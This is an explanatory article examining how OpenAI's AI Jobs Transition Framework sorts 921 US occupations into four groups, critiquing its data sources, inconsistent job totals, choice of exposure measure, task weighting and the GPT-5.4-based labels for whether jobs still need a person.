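# How OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework sorts 921 US occupations into four groups

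## What OpenAI published and the data it starts from

OpenAI published the AI Jobs Transition Framework in April 2026. It sorts 921 US occupations into four groups by the kind of pressure that AI may put on employment in the near term. The groups are "higher automation risk," "will reorganize," "grow with AI," and "less immediate change."

Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist at OpenAI, wrote the main report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026). It sets out the method and results in 30 pages, after a foreword by Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist since 2024. Axios published the first press coverage on April 16, an exclusive titled *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). On April 25, OpenAI published a shorter web article, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), filed under "Global Affairs".

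In June, *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) extended the method to more than 2,600 European occupations. It helps explain the US version because it states the cutoffs between the groups more fully. But Richmond re-estimated two of the three measures for Europe and renamed one group from "automation risk" to "automation potential", so details from the EU version may not hold for the United States.

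Most earlier work on AI and jobs measures exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Richmond thinks this is a reasonable starting point but not enough on its own. Lawyers, for example, have high exposure because AI can already draft contracts and summarize evidence. The occupation is unlikely to vanish, since clients and courts still want an accountable person. But the number of lawyers could still fall if each one can handle far more work and lower fees bring in few new clients. An exposure score can't distinguish between these outcomes.

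The framework therefore uses three questions about each occupation. Can AI do a large part of the work? Does the work still need a person, because the law requires one, the service depends on a relationship, or someone has to be physically present? If AI makes the work cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the gain in productivity? As an example of the last point, Chatterji told Axios that when coding tools first came out, people assumed there was a fixed amount of code to write, but now more people write code, and more people might pay for it. Richmond also asks whether people already use AI for these tasks. The report's introduction presents this as a check on the classification, but the methodology appendix lists observed use among the measures used for sorting.

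About 18% of jobs are in occupations at higher automation risk, where AI could do much of the work, no strict requirement calls for a person, and demand probably would not grow enough to make up for the labor saved. Another 24% are in occupations that will reorganize, which are also highly exposed and face too little extra demand, but still need a person for important parts of the work. Occupations that grow with AI have 12% of jobs. They are highly exposed, but lower costs could bring in enough new business to raise employment. The remaining 46% of jobs are in occupations with less immediate change, mostly because AI cannot yet do enough of the work for requirements for a person or changes in demand to matter much.

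Richmond writes that "these categories are not job-loss forecasts" and calls them a map of where pressure may emerge first. This is right in that the report gives no number of jobs, no date and no assumption about how fast employers will adopt AI, all of which a forecast would need. The only time horizon it specifies is the two to three years over which it estimates how demand responds to lower prices. But the group names still imply predictions. "Will reorganize" sounds more certain than Richmond's description of the occupations in that group, which "may see declining employment". Some readers did take the classification as a forecast. Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, told investors that 18% of jobs were at relatively higher risk of being eliminated. Richmond's phrase is "automation risk", and OpenAI notes that before this risk leads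 to job losses, employers have to redesign workflows, manage errors, and find out whether automation is cheaper than paying people.

### From occupations to jobs

An occupation is a category in the government's classification, such as "lawyers", and a job is one filled position within it. The framework sorts occupations, but its headline percentages are shares of jobs, so big occupations dominate them. For example, the United States has 3.8 million fast food and counter workers and 36,920 fundraising managers, so moving the first occupation to a different group would shift the percentages about a hundred times as much as moving the second.

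The framework's information about each occupation comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks, activities and skills. Software developers' tasks, for instance, include training users and meeting with management as well as writing code. Richmond treats an occupation as a bundle of such tasks, weighted by estimates of how much of the workload each one takes up. The same descriptions are also used to judge how demand would respond to lower prices. The classification therefore reflects what an occupation typically involves, and it cannot distinguish between people who have the same job title but spend their days very differently.

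The database also largely explains why the framework covers 921 occupations. O*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles but provides detailed information for only 923 of them, which it calls "data-level" occupations. The other 93 are military occupations and catch-all categories with names ending in "all other". They have no task lists to rate, so they would have to be left out. The framework covers two fewer than the remaining 923, and OpenAI does not identify those two or give a reason for leaving them out.

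Counting jobs requires a second source, because the task database contains no employment figures. The standard source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), which reports May 2024 results from a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. The survey covers roughly 830 occupations and the framework covers 921, so the two lists do not match one to one. For example, the survey gives a single figure of 4.0 million for home health and personal care aides. Richmond discusses home health aides and personal care aides as separate occupations, so the 4.0 million had to be divided between them. The task database also lists some specialties separately, such as chief sustainability officers, whom the survey counts only as part of chief executives.

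One can split the jobs evenly, use older data to guess the proportions, or drop the specialties and keep the parent occupation. OpenAI evidently did not drop all the specialties, since 921 occupations remain on the list. A note to one of the US charts refers to 2024 employment, and the EU version also uses 2024 employment for the American occupations, but neither document explains how the jobs were divided. The choice affects the headline percentages only when the parts of a split occupation fall into different groups.

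The survey covers wage and salary workers. It leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, people who work for private households, the military and most of agriculture. It therefore misses some people whose work AI can affect, such as freelance graphic designers and partners in unincorporated law firms. If the framework takes its job counts from this survey, as the totals suggest, the report's "99.7% of U.S. employment" means 99.7% of the payroll jobs that the survey covers.

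### The conflicting job totals

OpenAI has published three different totals for the number of jobs in the framework. The report's flowchart shows 147.9 million jobs in the 921 occupations, while its text gives 153.7 million jobs in more than 900 occupations, or 99.7% of US employment. The web article's text rounds the flowchart's total to "approximately 148 million", but its chart shows 152 million.

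All of these are close to totals from the same government survey in different years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2023) gives a total of 147,886,000 jobs for May 2022, which rounds to the number in the flowchart. For May 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024) puts 18.5 million office and administrative jobs at 12.2% of employment, which implies a total of about 152 million. The May 2024 total is 154,187,380. OpenAI most likely mixed figures from three annual releases, but it does not explain the discrepancy, so this is an inference from the numbers. The percentages in the table are also inferences.

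| Where the total appears | Jobs | Nearest survey total | Share of May 2024 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond, flowchart | 147.9 million | May 2022: 147.9 million | 95.9% |
| OpenAI, text | about 148 million | May 2022: 147.9 million | 96.0% |
| OpenAI, chart | 152 million | May 2023: about 152 million | 98.6% |
| Richmond, text | 153.7 million | May 2024: 154.2 million | 99.7% |

The 99.7% figure fits 153.7 million, not 147.9 million. The lower number is only 95.9% of the May 2024 total. It is 100% of the May 2022 total, and 99.7% of that total would be 147.4 million.

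The four percentages are the same in both flowcharts, even though the totals differ by about 4 million jobs. The shares may have changed so little between survey years that rounding hides the difference, or someone may have updated the label but not the calculation. Converting the percentages into numbers of jobs therefore requires choosing a total: 18% is about 26.6 million jobs using the flowchart's total, and about 27.7 million using the total in the text.

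The 99.7% figure leaves only about half a million jobs outside the framework. But the task database has no tasks for the catch-all categories, which are large. One of them alone, "business operations specialists, all other", had 1.1 million jobs in May 2022. If the framework covers 99.7% of the survey's jobs, it must be treating many of these workers as though they did the tasks of some other occupation. That may be a sensible approximation, and government statisticians do something similar when they combine the two sources. But it means the framework can count a job as covered without having data on what the person in it does.

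### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells the technology whose effects the framework estimates, and it produced or helped produce nearly all of the evidence. The ratings of what AI can do come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, some of them OpenAI researchers. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to judge which occupations still need a person, and also used its models to estimate how demand would respond to lower prices. The data on actual AI use are proprietary records of work-related ChatGPT conversations, which the company aggregated and anonymized. The main data from outside OpenAI are the government's occupational descriptions and employment statistics.

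The company has a political interest as well as a commercial one. Richmond ends with policy suggestions for each of the four groups and refers readers to OpenAI's proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI timed the EU version to coincide with Chatterji's meetings with policymakers in Brussels.

These interests could push the numbers in either direction. OpenAI might like to find that most jobs are safe for now, because the public is anxious about layoffs, or that AI can do much of employers' work, because it sells AI to them. Having an interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside checking more valuable, and the report gives outsiders little to check. It describes the instructions to the models without printing them in full, and it names only selected occupations from each group. In the EU version, Richmond notes that reproducing the estimates requires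 the exact prompts and the exact version of the model.

OpenAI has since released part of the usage data. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), published in October, gives figures on 165 categories of work activity across nearly 100 countries, which researchers can compare with other economic data. However, the categories are broader than the framework's individual tasks, and the data cover only ChatGPT use, so researchers can't use them to check whether the models' judgments about human necessity and demand are accurate.

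Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed the report in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. He called it "insightful" and said it fits the way economists increasingly think about technology, in which a job is a bundle of tasks that a new tool can rearrange. He also agreed that the analysis should account for demand. Cheaper software could lead to more jobs for software engineers, he argued, but cheaper output will do little to increase the employment of CEOs, since each company needs only one.

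In the same review, Strain disclosed, "I have been working with OpenAI", and praised the company's commitment to sharing what it learns from its users, so his review is not an independent assessment. He mainly defends the idea that regulation and demand affect what a technology does to employment, which few economists would deny. He does not examine whether a language model can measure regulation and demand in each occupation well enough to sort all 921. He is as cautious as Richmond about the longer term, writing that "we know very little."

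## Measuring how much of an occupation's work AI could do

The framework starts with theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks a language model could affect, alone or with added software. If exposure is too low, the occupation goes into the "less immediate change" group, regardless of its other measures. The measure uses task labels from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which cover more than 19,000 O*NET tasks.

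### The 2023 labels

Raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. Quality counted as unchanged if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters labeled a task E0 (no exposure) if the model saved little or no time or lowered the quality, and E1 (direct exposure) if a worker could halve the time just by using ChatGPT or OpenAI's similar Playground tool. They labeled it E2 if the model alone would not be enough, but developers could build software on top of it that would halve the time. Casetext, for example, paired a language model with legal search to give lawyers more accurate results. Raters used a separate label, E3, for tasks that needed image capabilities, but the analysis merged it with E2.

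Exposure in this sense covers both help and replacement. Drafting a contract gets the same label whether a model halves the time a lawyer needs or drafts the contract without a lawyer. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and they expected real time savings to be smaller than the labels suggest. A task does not count as exposed if a model saves only a third of the time it takes, even if millions of people do that task every day.

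Both people and GPT-4 applied the rubric. The people mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and can appear in several occupations. The researchers labeled the activities that clearly needed physical skill, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest. They usually did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, which caused problems with activities such as "execute sales or other financial transactions". That activity covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails customers to confirm orders. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, using a prompt the researchers had adjusted to bring its ratings closer to human ones.

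People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave this label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their labels was 0.22. On whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, they agreed 82% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The labels are therefore more reliable on whether AI could affect a task than on whether it would need extra software to do so. The chance figures are calculated from the published averages.

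### Which sum OpenAI used

Eloundou and colleagues added up the labels in three ways. Alpha counts only directly exposed tasks and serves as a lower bound. Beta also counts tasks that need extra software, but at half weight because someone still has to invest in building that software. Zeta counts those tasks fully and serves as an upper bound. With GPT-4's labels, the average occupation scores 14% under alpha, 34% under beta and 55% under zeta.

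Richmond does not name any of these sums, but the wording suggests zeta. A task counts as exposed if a language model could affect it "either with additional tools or directly through the model itself". In Richmond's example, an occupation whose workers spend 70% of their time on such tasks has an exposure of 70%, so none of those tasks are counted at half weight.

The published results also fit zeta. Average exposure is 90.0% for jobs at higher automation risk, 72.4% for jobs that grow with AI, 67.1% for jobs that will reorganize and 27.4% for jobs with less immediate change. Richmond does not report an average weighted by each group's share of jobs, but it works out to about 54%, close to the zeta average and far above the beta average. The comparison is rough because the 2023 averages did not weight occupations by employment or tasks by time.

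Zeta is a generous choice because it counts a task that still needs a product nobody has built the same as one that a worker can already speed up in a chat window. Eloundou and colleagues used beta for most of their analysis, including their widely quoted estimate that 19% of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed. Going by the human labels, that share is 3% if software built on top of the model doesn't count and 49% if it counts in full, as it does under zeta.

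Richmond also does not say whether the framework uses the human labels, GPT-4's labels or some combination. A comment on one chart mentions a "mean score" from the 2023 paper but does not explain what was averaged. The choice matters because the average occupation's zeta score is 46% with the human labels and 55% with GPT-4's.

### From task labels to an occupation's score

To get from tasks to an occupation, OpenAI weights each task by time:

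Exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × label)

The label is 1 for an exposed task and 0 for any other. The example below uses invented hours and labels for an insurance adjuster with five tasks. The two columns show the same job in a firm where adjusters mostly work at a desk and in one where they spend more time visiting damaged property.

| Task | Label | Hours, desk-heavy | Hours, field-heavy |
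|---|---|---|---|
| Write claim reports | Direct (E1) | 8 | 5 |
| Answer routine emails | Direct (E1) | 4 | 3 |
| Check claims against company records | With added software (E2) | 10 | 6 |
| Inspect damaged property | None (E0) | 12 | 20 |
| Negotiate settlements | None (E0) | 6 | 6 |
| **Score under alpha** | | 30% | 20% |
| **Score under beta** | | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| **Score under zeta** | | 55% | 35% |

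The desk-heavy adjuster spends 22 of 40 hours on exposed tasks, which gives a zeta score of 55%. The field-heavy adjuster has the same tasks with the same labels but spends only 14 hours on the exposed ones, which gives 35%. With the 50% cutoff in the EU version of the framework, that difference alone would move the occupation into the group with less immediate change.

The weighting in the 2023 paper would not reflect this, because it ignores hours and counts tasks that O*NET classes as "core" twice as much as those it classes as "supplemental". If answering emails were the adjuster's only supplemental task, the zeta score would be 56% in both firms. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that ignoring the relative importance of tasks gave odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

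Weighting by time is therefore an improvement, provided the hours are accurate. Richmond does not say where the weights come from, and they can't come directly from O*NET, whose surveys cover how often workers do a task and how important it is, but not how long it takes.

In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (August 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues estimated how much time workers in 876 occupations spend on each task. They multiplied how often workers do a task, according to O*NET's surveys, by how long it takes each time. To estimate the durations, they had GPT-5.2 judge which task in a pair from the same occupation takes longer. They turned the answers into a ranking, then solved for durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

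The researchers checked the rankings with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers. The method's rank correlations with the workers' consensus ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about as high as a typical individual worker's. Getting the hours right is harder than getting the order right. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped part of it. Their time shares correlate at only 0.55 with earlier estimates by Tamkin and McCrory, who asked a language model for the shares directly.

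The weights given to tasks can change the results substantially. Whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3% of the variation in estimated time spent on tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced that distinction with their time shares, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations fell out of the top 25. Nine of those were clerical or customer service occupations, and their replacements included actuaries, economists and statisticians. Massage therapists' exposure fell from 44% to 16%, because exposed tasks such as keeping treatment records take up little of their day. Actuaries' exposure rose from 37% to 89%, because they spend most of their time on analysis and calculation.

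These scores use an updated version of the rubric, so they are not the framework's own numbers, but they show how much the choice of weights matters. Current estimates are probably good enough to distinguish a massage therapist from an actuary. They are much less dependable for an occupation near a cutoff, where a difference of a few hours a week could change its group.

One of Richmond's charts uses a different quantity. It places occupations by the share of task time that is "strongly AI-applicable", with a line at roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, but the report never defines "strongly". The term is unlikely to mean direct exposure alone, because direct exposure averages only 14% and few occupations would reach the line. The EU version applies its cutoff to "total theoretical exposure" instead, and Richmond explains that this cutoff is not a direct conversion of the 15 hours. The word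 "total" suggests that strongly applicable time is only part of theoretical exposure, but neither document confirms this.

### Labels that are three years old

The main weakness of the exposure measure is that its labels date from 2023. Raters had to imagine a model like those in ChatGPT at the time, from the GPT-3.5 family. Such a model worked with text and code, and anything involving images counted as an added capability. Richmond writes that AI capabilities have "dramatically accelerated" since then, but uses the labels unchanged and does not mention their age in the report's caveats.

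OpenAI could have updated the old labels. It already used its own models for the other two measures, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent only $250 on having GPT-5.2 compare tasks. There is still a case for the old labels because they are public, other researchers have studied them closely, and people produced some of them, unlike the framework's ratings of human necessity and demand.

Although models have improved a lot, the old labels don't necessarily understate exposure, because a new label changes an occupation's zeta score only if the task switches between exposed and not exposed. If a task used to need special software and an ordinary AI agent can now do it by browsing the web, its label changes from E2 to E1, but the zeta score stays the same. The score rises only if AI can now speed up a task that raters had marked as unexposed, and it falls if the raters were too optimistic about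 what added software could do.

There is evidence that they were. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, May 2026) rated all 18,796 tasks in a recent O*NET release. It kept the halving test but assumed a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use standard office software. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did the rating. For each task, the researchers searched more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for relevant passages about AI. They gave the models any they found, along with survey data on working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. The models had to split each task into parts and rate the parts before choosing a label for the task.

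Far fewer tasks were rated as needing added software. Some had become directly exposed, as one would expect from better models, but the share with no exposure also grew. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this growth to the evidence and the information about physical and in-person work, which made the models less likely to predict time savings in borderline cases. They do not think it means AI has become weaker.

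To test whether the evidence improved the labels, the researchers also ran the models without it. In a sample of 200 tasks where the labels differed, a majority of five annotators preferred the evidence-based label for 70% of the tasks and the other label for 24%. This is encouraging, but the annotators were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed only moderately. For about 40% of occupations, the search found no relevant passage for any task, so the models labeled those tasks without evidence.

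In November, the same team published a larger version with seven models, which shows how much the results depend on which categories of exposure are added together. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that GPT-4 labeled 13.5% of tasks as directly exposed in 2023 and another 41.4% as exposed with added software or image capabilities. Six of the seven new models labeled more tasks as directly exposed, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the second category.

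The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 50%. For the last column, the researchers weighted the seven models to bring the scores closer to how people use Anthropic's Claude. In practice, this weighting favored the most cautious model.

| Credit for tasks needing added software | 2023 labels | New labels | New labels, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
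| None (alpha) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half (beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full (zeta) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new labels more than double the number of highly exposed workers if added software gets no credit, but reduce it by about a third if it gets full credit, which OpenAI appears to give. Updating the labels would therefore probably move jobs out of the framework's three highly exposed groups and into the one with less immediate change. How many jobs would move depends on OpenAI's time weights and cutoff. Another hint that OpenAI used zeta is that the table's figure of 74.1 million is about 57% of the workers in the data, close to the 54% of jobs in the three highly exposed groups.

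Much of the drop comes from how the researchers set up the rating. Without the evidence, the working conditions or the instruction to split up tasks, the same seven models produced a beta count of 69.0 million instead of 39.0 million. So new models do not necessarily produce lower scores, and someone who gave the old rubric to a current model might conclude that exposure had risen sharply.

Adjusted beta scores fell by at least five percentage points for 65% of occupations and rose by as much for 7%. Court reporters fell from 96% to 21%. Richmond uses them as an example of an occupation with very high exposure that still needs people, because in most jurisdictions a human must certify the transcript. On the new score they would not be highly exposed, even with full credit for added software, which could at most double their score to 42%. General pediatricians fell from 48% to 5%. Paralegals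 rose from 53% to 86%, but that would matter less for the classification because they were already above 50%.

The new labels seem to be better at distinguishing between office tasks. Mouchel and colleagues took tasks that the 2023 labels count as exposed and tested whether the beta scores could identify those for which people use Claude. When one task with such use was paired with one without, the 2023 scores identified the right one 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The new scores did so 64% to 67% of the time. Zeta would do no better than chance, because it gives all of these tasks the same score.

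*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure, which rates tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score). Its ratings have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 beta scores overall, but only about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. The beta scores separate desk work from physical work well, which is enough to identify many of the jobs with less immediate change. They are much less useful for distinguishing among office jobs.

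### How much the rater matters

In June, Lund, Euyang and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticized the continued use of the 2023 scores more broadly in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). They point out that the best models by then scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They also cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the original rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models, and scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. This variation between models is a more serious problem than the age of the labels, because relabeling with one newer model would not solve it. OpenAI would need to use several models and show how much the groups change from one to another.

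Lund and colleagues also object to treating a job as a list of separate tasks, because it leaves out relationships, unwritten knowledge and how tasks depend on one another. Eloundou and colleagues had acknowledged that their analysis would largely fail if tasks were not a valid way to describe work. Richmond accepts part of this criticism, noting that the framework simplifies how tasks fit together and so may overstate the risk of substitution.

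They also object that O*NET describes American workplaces, which matters directly for the EU version. Richmond applied the US exposure scores to European occupations using an official table of matches, giving looser matches less weight. Nearly half of the 4,210 matches are of the loosest kind. The European scores therefore have all the weaknesses of the 2023 labels, plus any errors the matching adds.

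Tests of finished work avoid some of these problems because they measure what AI does instead of what a rater thinks it could do. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. The index doesn't measure exposure, since agents have to deliver whole projects and all the projects are remote work. But such a fast rise suggests that some tasks raters marked as unexposed in 2023 would now pass the halving test. That would move occupations toward the highly exposed groups, though stricter rating would have the opposite effect.

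Stricter rating would also make OpenAI's framework count the need for a person twice. In 2023, raters had trouble with tasks where a regulation or social norm calls for human judgment or empathy, such as counseling. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues used in May settles many of these cases by marking a task as unexposed if it mostly depends on personal interaction that AI can't replace, or if someone has to sign off in person. That is reasonable for a standalone exposure score, but in OpenAI's framework the same requirement would lower the occupation's exposure and then count again when GPT-5.4 judges whether the job still needs a person.

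## Judging whether the job still needs a person

OpenAI uses its second measure, human necessity, to try to identify occupations that would still need people even if AI could do most of their tasks. Each occupation gets one of four labels. The first three definitions below come from the US report, and the name of the fourth label comes from the EU version.

| Category | When it applies | Examples |
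|---|---|---|
| Physical | The work takes physical action, such as in-person care or field inspection | Plumbers, physical therapists |
| Regulatory or accountability | A licensed person has to approve or decide, or someone has to take responsibility for the result | Judges, lawyers |
| Relational | The value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection | Teachers |
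| Residual | None of these requirements applies | Customer service representatives |

An occupation in the residual category may still employ many people. The label means only that OpenAI found no physical, regulatory or relational requirement for a person to do the work. In the EU version, this category also includes travel agents and renewable energy consultants.

### One label per occupation

Many occupations need a person for several reasons, in which case Richmond gives priority to physical necessity, then regulatory, then relational necessity. Midwives, for example, have to care for patients in person, carry professional responsibility and depend on a relationship with the patient. The EU version labels them physical.

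This order keeps the labels simple, but they don't show how many reasons an occupation has for needing a person. Shelf stockers would also count as physical under the definition. If robots could one day do the physical work, midwives would still have professional responsibilities that shelf stockers don't, but the label doesn't show this. In the EU version, Richmond writes that the category identifies the "dominant reason" for needing a person. A fixed order can't do that, because it picks the first reason that applies, even if another matters more.

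The labels also don't show how much of the work needs a person. Richmond writes that the measure evaluates "the strength of the need for a human worker", but the categories have no scale. A nurse may spend most of a shift with patients, and another professional may spend only minutes signing a document, the one task in that job that needs a person, but both jobs count as needing a person.

Mix-ups among the first three categories probably have little effect on the final classification, because the sorting rule appears to depend on whether a person is necessary, not on why. Confusing any of them with the residual category matters much more.

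### Court reporters, lawyers, nurses and teachers

Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most US jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript. This is the clearest example of a legal requirement outweighing what AI can do. Certifying is only part of the work, however, so if software drafted the transcripts and reporters only checked and certified them, courts would still need reporters, but perhaps far fewer.

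Lawyers have broader protection because regulation keeps AI from doing many parts of their work. The US report and the EU version both put lawyers in the regulatory category, which fits the definitions and the priority order.

Nurses are harder to classify. In the US report, Richmond writes that "physical and accountability necessity remain central" for them because they treat patients at the bedside. Physical necessity comes first, so nurses should be in the physical category, where the EU version puts them. But the US report's description of its chart lists them as an example of relational necessity, which comes last.

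There is a similar problem with teachers. Richmond writes that they must be physically present in the classroom, but lists them as relational. The EU version also labels secondary-school teachers relational, on the grounds that instruction, classroom management and trust depend on a person. This fits the priority order only if physical necessity means hands-on work and not just being in the room, which the published definition leaves unclear.

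The EU version's label for crisis social workers doesn't seem to follow the order of priority either. Richmond labels them relational, while acknowledging that their role involves professional accountability, which should take priority over relationships.

Nursing and teaching jobs need a person under any of these interpretations. But the inconsistencies suggest that OpenAI did not apply the priority order mechanically, which is more worrying for occupations where it is unclear whether a person is needed.

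### Customer service and the "strict" version

The framework uses what Richmond calls the stricter version of human necessity, which ignores customers' general preference for dealing with people. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of a "virtual customer service representative", but that many people still prefer to talk to a human. Because the stricter version doesn't count that preference, the framework treats customer service representatives as having no human necessity. Axios reported that the occupation is among the jobs at higher automation risk.

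There is good reason to be strict, because people may say they want a human but accept a chatbot that solves the problem faster, so a preference protects a job less than a law does. But the line is hard to draw, because relational necessity also rests on preference. Richmond describes it as "largely based on what people prefer today". The difference would have to be that customers pay partly for the relationship in some services, such as therapy, while in others it only makes the experience more pleasant. Someone calling to close a dead parent's account might disagree with the framework's placement of customer service.

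Sales jobs are another hard case. The main definition of relational necessity includes persuasion, but in the methodology appendix Richmond describes the strict version as focusing on "live care and teaching", licensed or accountable judgment, and physical work. If the strict version excludes persuasion, many sales jobs may lose the only reason they were classed as needing a person.

OpenAI's web article blurs the distinction further. Its first reason why people remain essential is that "customers want human interaction", which the strict version excludes. Neither the article nor the report gives results for a broader version, so readers can't see how many jobs would change groups if customer preferences counted.

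### Shares of titles, not workers

The EU version classifies 49% of its 2,609 occupation titles as physical, 28% as regulatory, 9% as relational and 14% as residual. Human necessity is one of the two measures that Richmond re-estimated for Europe, so the US shares may differ.

The percentages are shares of occupation titles, so a rare specialty counts as much as an occupation with a million workers. In an economy with nine physical specialties of 1,000 workers each and one residual occupation of 91,000 workers, 90% of titles would be physical, but 91% of workers would have a residual job. The European figures therefore don't mean that 86% of European workers have jobs that need a person. Richmond shows employment-weighted shares in a separate chart.

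The residual category contains 14% of titles, and Richmond puts 14% of European employment at higher automation potential. These figures match by coincidence and describe different groups. Travel agents, for example, are in the residual category, but under the EU version, lower prices should expand demand for their work.

Relational necessity comes last in the priority order, so its 9% share should cover only occupations to which neither of the other requirements applies. The share of occupations that depend on relationships is probably higher.

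### Two accounts of the procedure

Richmond writes in the main text that OpenAI labeled the occupations by "asking GPT-5.4 to categorize each occupation". The methodology appendix instead describes "applying structured rules to occupational titles and descriptions" and doesn't mention a model.

Fixed rules might search the descriptions for words such as "license" or "patient". Anyone who had the rules could then reproduce the labels exactly, but the rules would miss any requirement that the description leaves out. GPT-5.4 could draw on what it learned in training about licensing and court procedure, but it could also get the law wrong, and its answers might change from one run to the next.

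The two accounts may still describe the same thing. The appendix describes the demand measure in almost the same words, and another appendix shows that a language model produced those numbers by following detailed instructions. In the EU version, Richmond also calls the human necessity labels "model-based estimates". So the "structured rules" were most likely instructions in a prompt, though this is an inference.

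The US report omits the prompt, the rules and the full list of labels. It also doesn't give figures for how often GPT-5.4 changed its answer when asked again, or how often its answers matched those of people who know the work. Richmond writes that a technical appendix with more details and robustness checks will follow. The EU report gives the exact version of the procedure used to estimate demand and productivity, but not of the one used to judge human necessity.

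An error rate would be especially useful because some of these labels have a right answer. State licensing requirements for occupations are public record, so researchers could check many of the regulatory labels against the law.

### How other researchers checked their models

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, checked a different measure much more extensively. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), Gan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 19,265 O*NET tasks from 0 to 100. High scores meant producing something, such as a report, and low scores meant judging something, such as whether to approve a loan. Gan gave the model each task without the occupation it came from.

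Four people then scored a random sample of 200 tasks using the same definition. They did not see the occupations, the model's scores or one another's answers. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how well the human coders agreed with one another, and they did not agree very well. On average, two coders' scores had a correlation of 0.52 and differed by about 24 points for the same task. Gan therefore left out one coder at a time and tested how well that person and the model each matched the average of the other three. The model did better than the person every time, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the people.

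Gan does not treat the human average as the truth, because no outside standard exists for this measure. The audit also provides little evidence about scores for whole occupations, since only 16 of the 180 sampled occupations had more than one task. Gan archived the prompts, scores and coders' answers, so other researchers can examine the work.

In the study, two more models also scored 500 tasks, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 with each other. Models can agree almost perfectly on questions that divide people, so a second model's agreement with GPT-5.4 would not show that GPT-5.4's labels are right.

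OpenAI could run a similar audit of human necessity with little effort. Several people could read the descriptions of 200 occupations and choose a category for each without seeing GPT-5.4's answer. If the US share of residual titles were close to Europe's 14%, a random sample would include only about 28 of them, so adding more occupations near that boundary would make sense.

Some evidence suggests that models judge accountability less well than AI's technical ability. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), four open-weight models rated work activities on whether AI could do them and on how serious a failure would be, from minor inefficiency to lawsuits and deaths. The researchers had 31 experts rate 100 of the same activities. The rank correlation between experts and models was 0.88 on technical ability, but only 0.53 on risk for the experts in fields such as law, ethics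 and management.

The gap between the experts' and the models' ratings was widest for the 34 activities on which the models disagreed most with one another. The legal and management experts gave these an average risk of 2.86 out of 5, compared with 2.51 from the models. Where the models all agreed, the experts gave slightly lower ratings than the models did, so the experts were not always more cautious.

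If GPT-5.4 has the same tendency, it will miss some accountability requirements and put too many occupations in the residual category. Gao and Huang used models small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so GPT-5.4 may not share the tendency. The consequences of a failure also differ from a requirement for a person, though they are often the reason for one.

### When the requirements change

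Richmond concedes that human necessity can change "as technology advances", for example through better robots, "or as societal preferences evolve". Richmond doesn't mention courts or legislatures there, though they can suddenly change whether the law requires a person to do a job.

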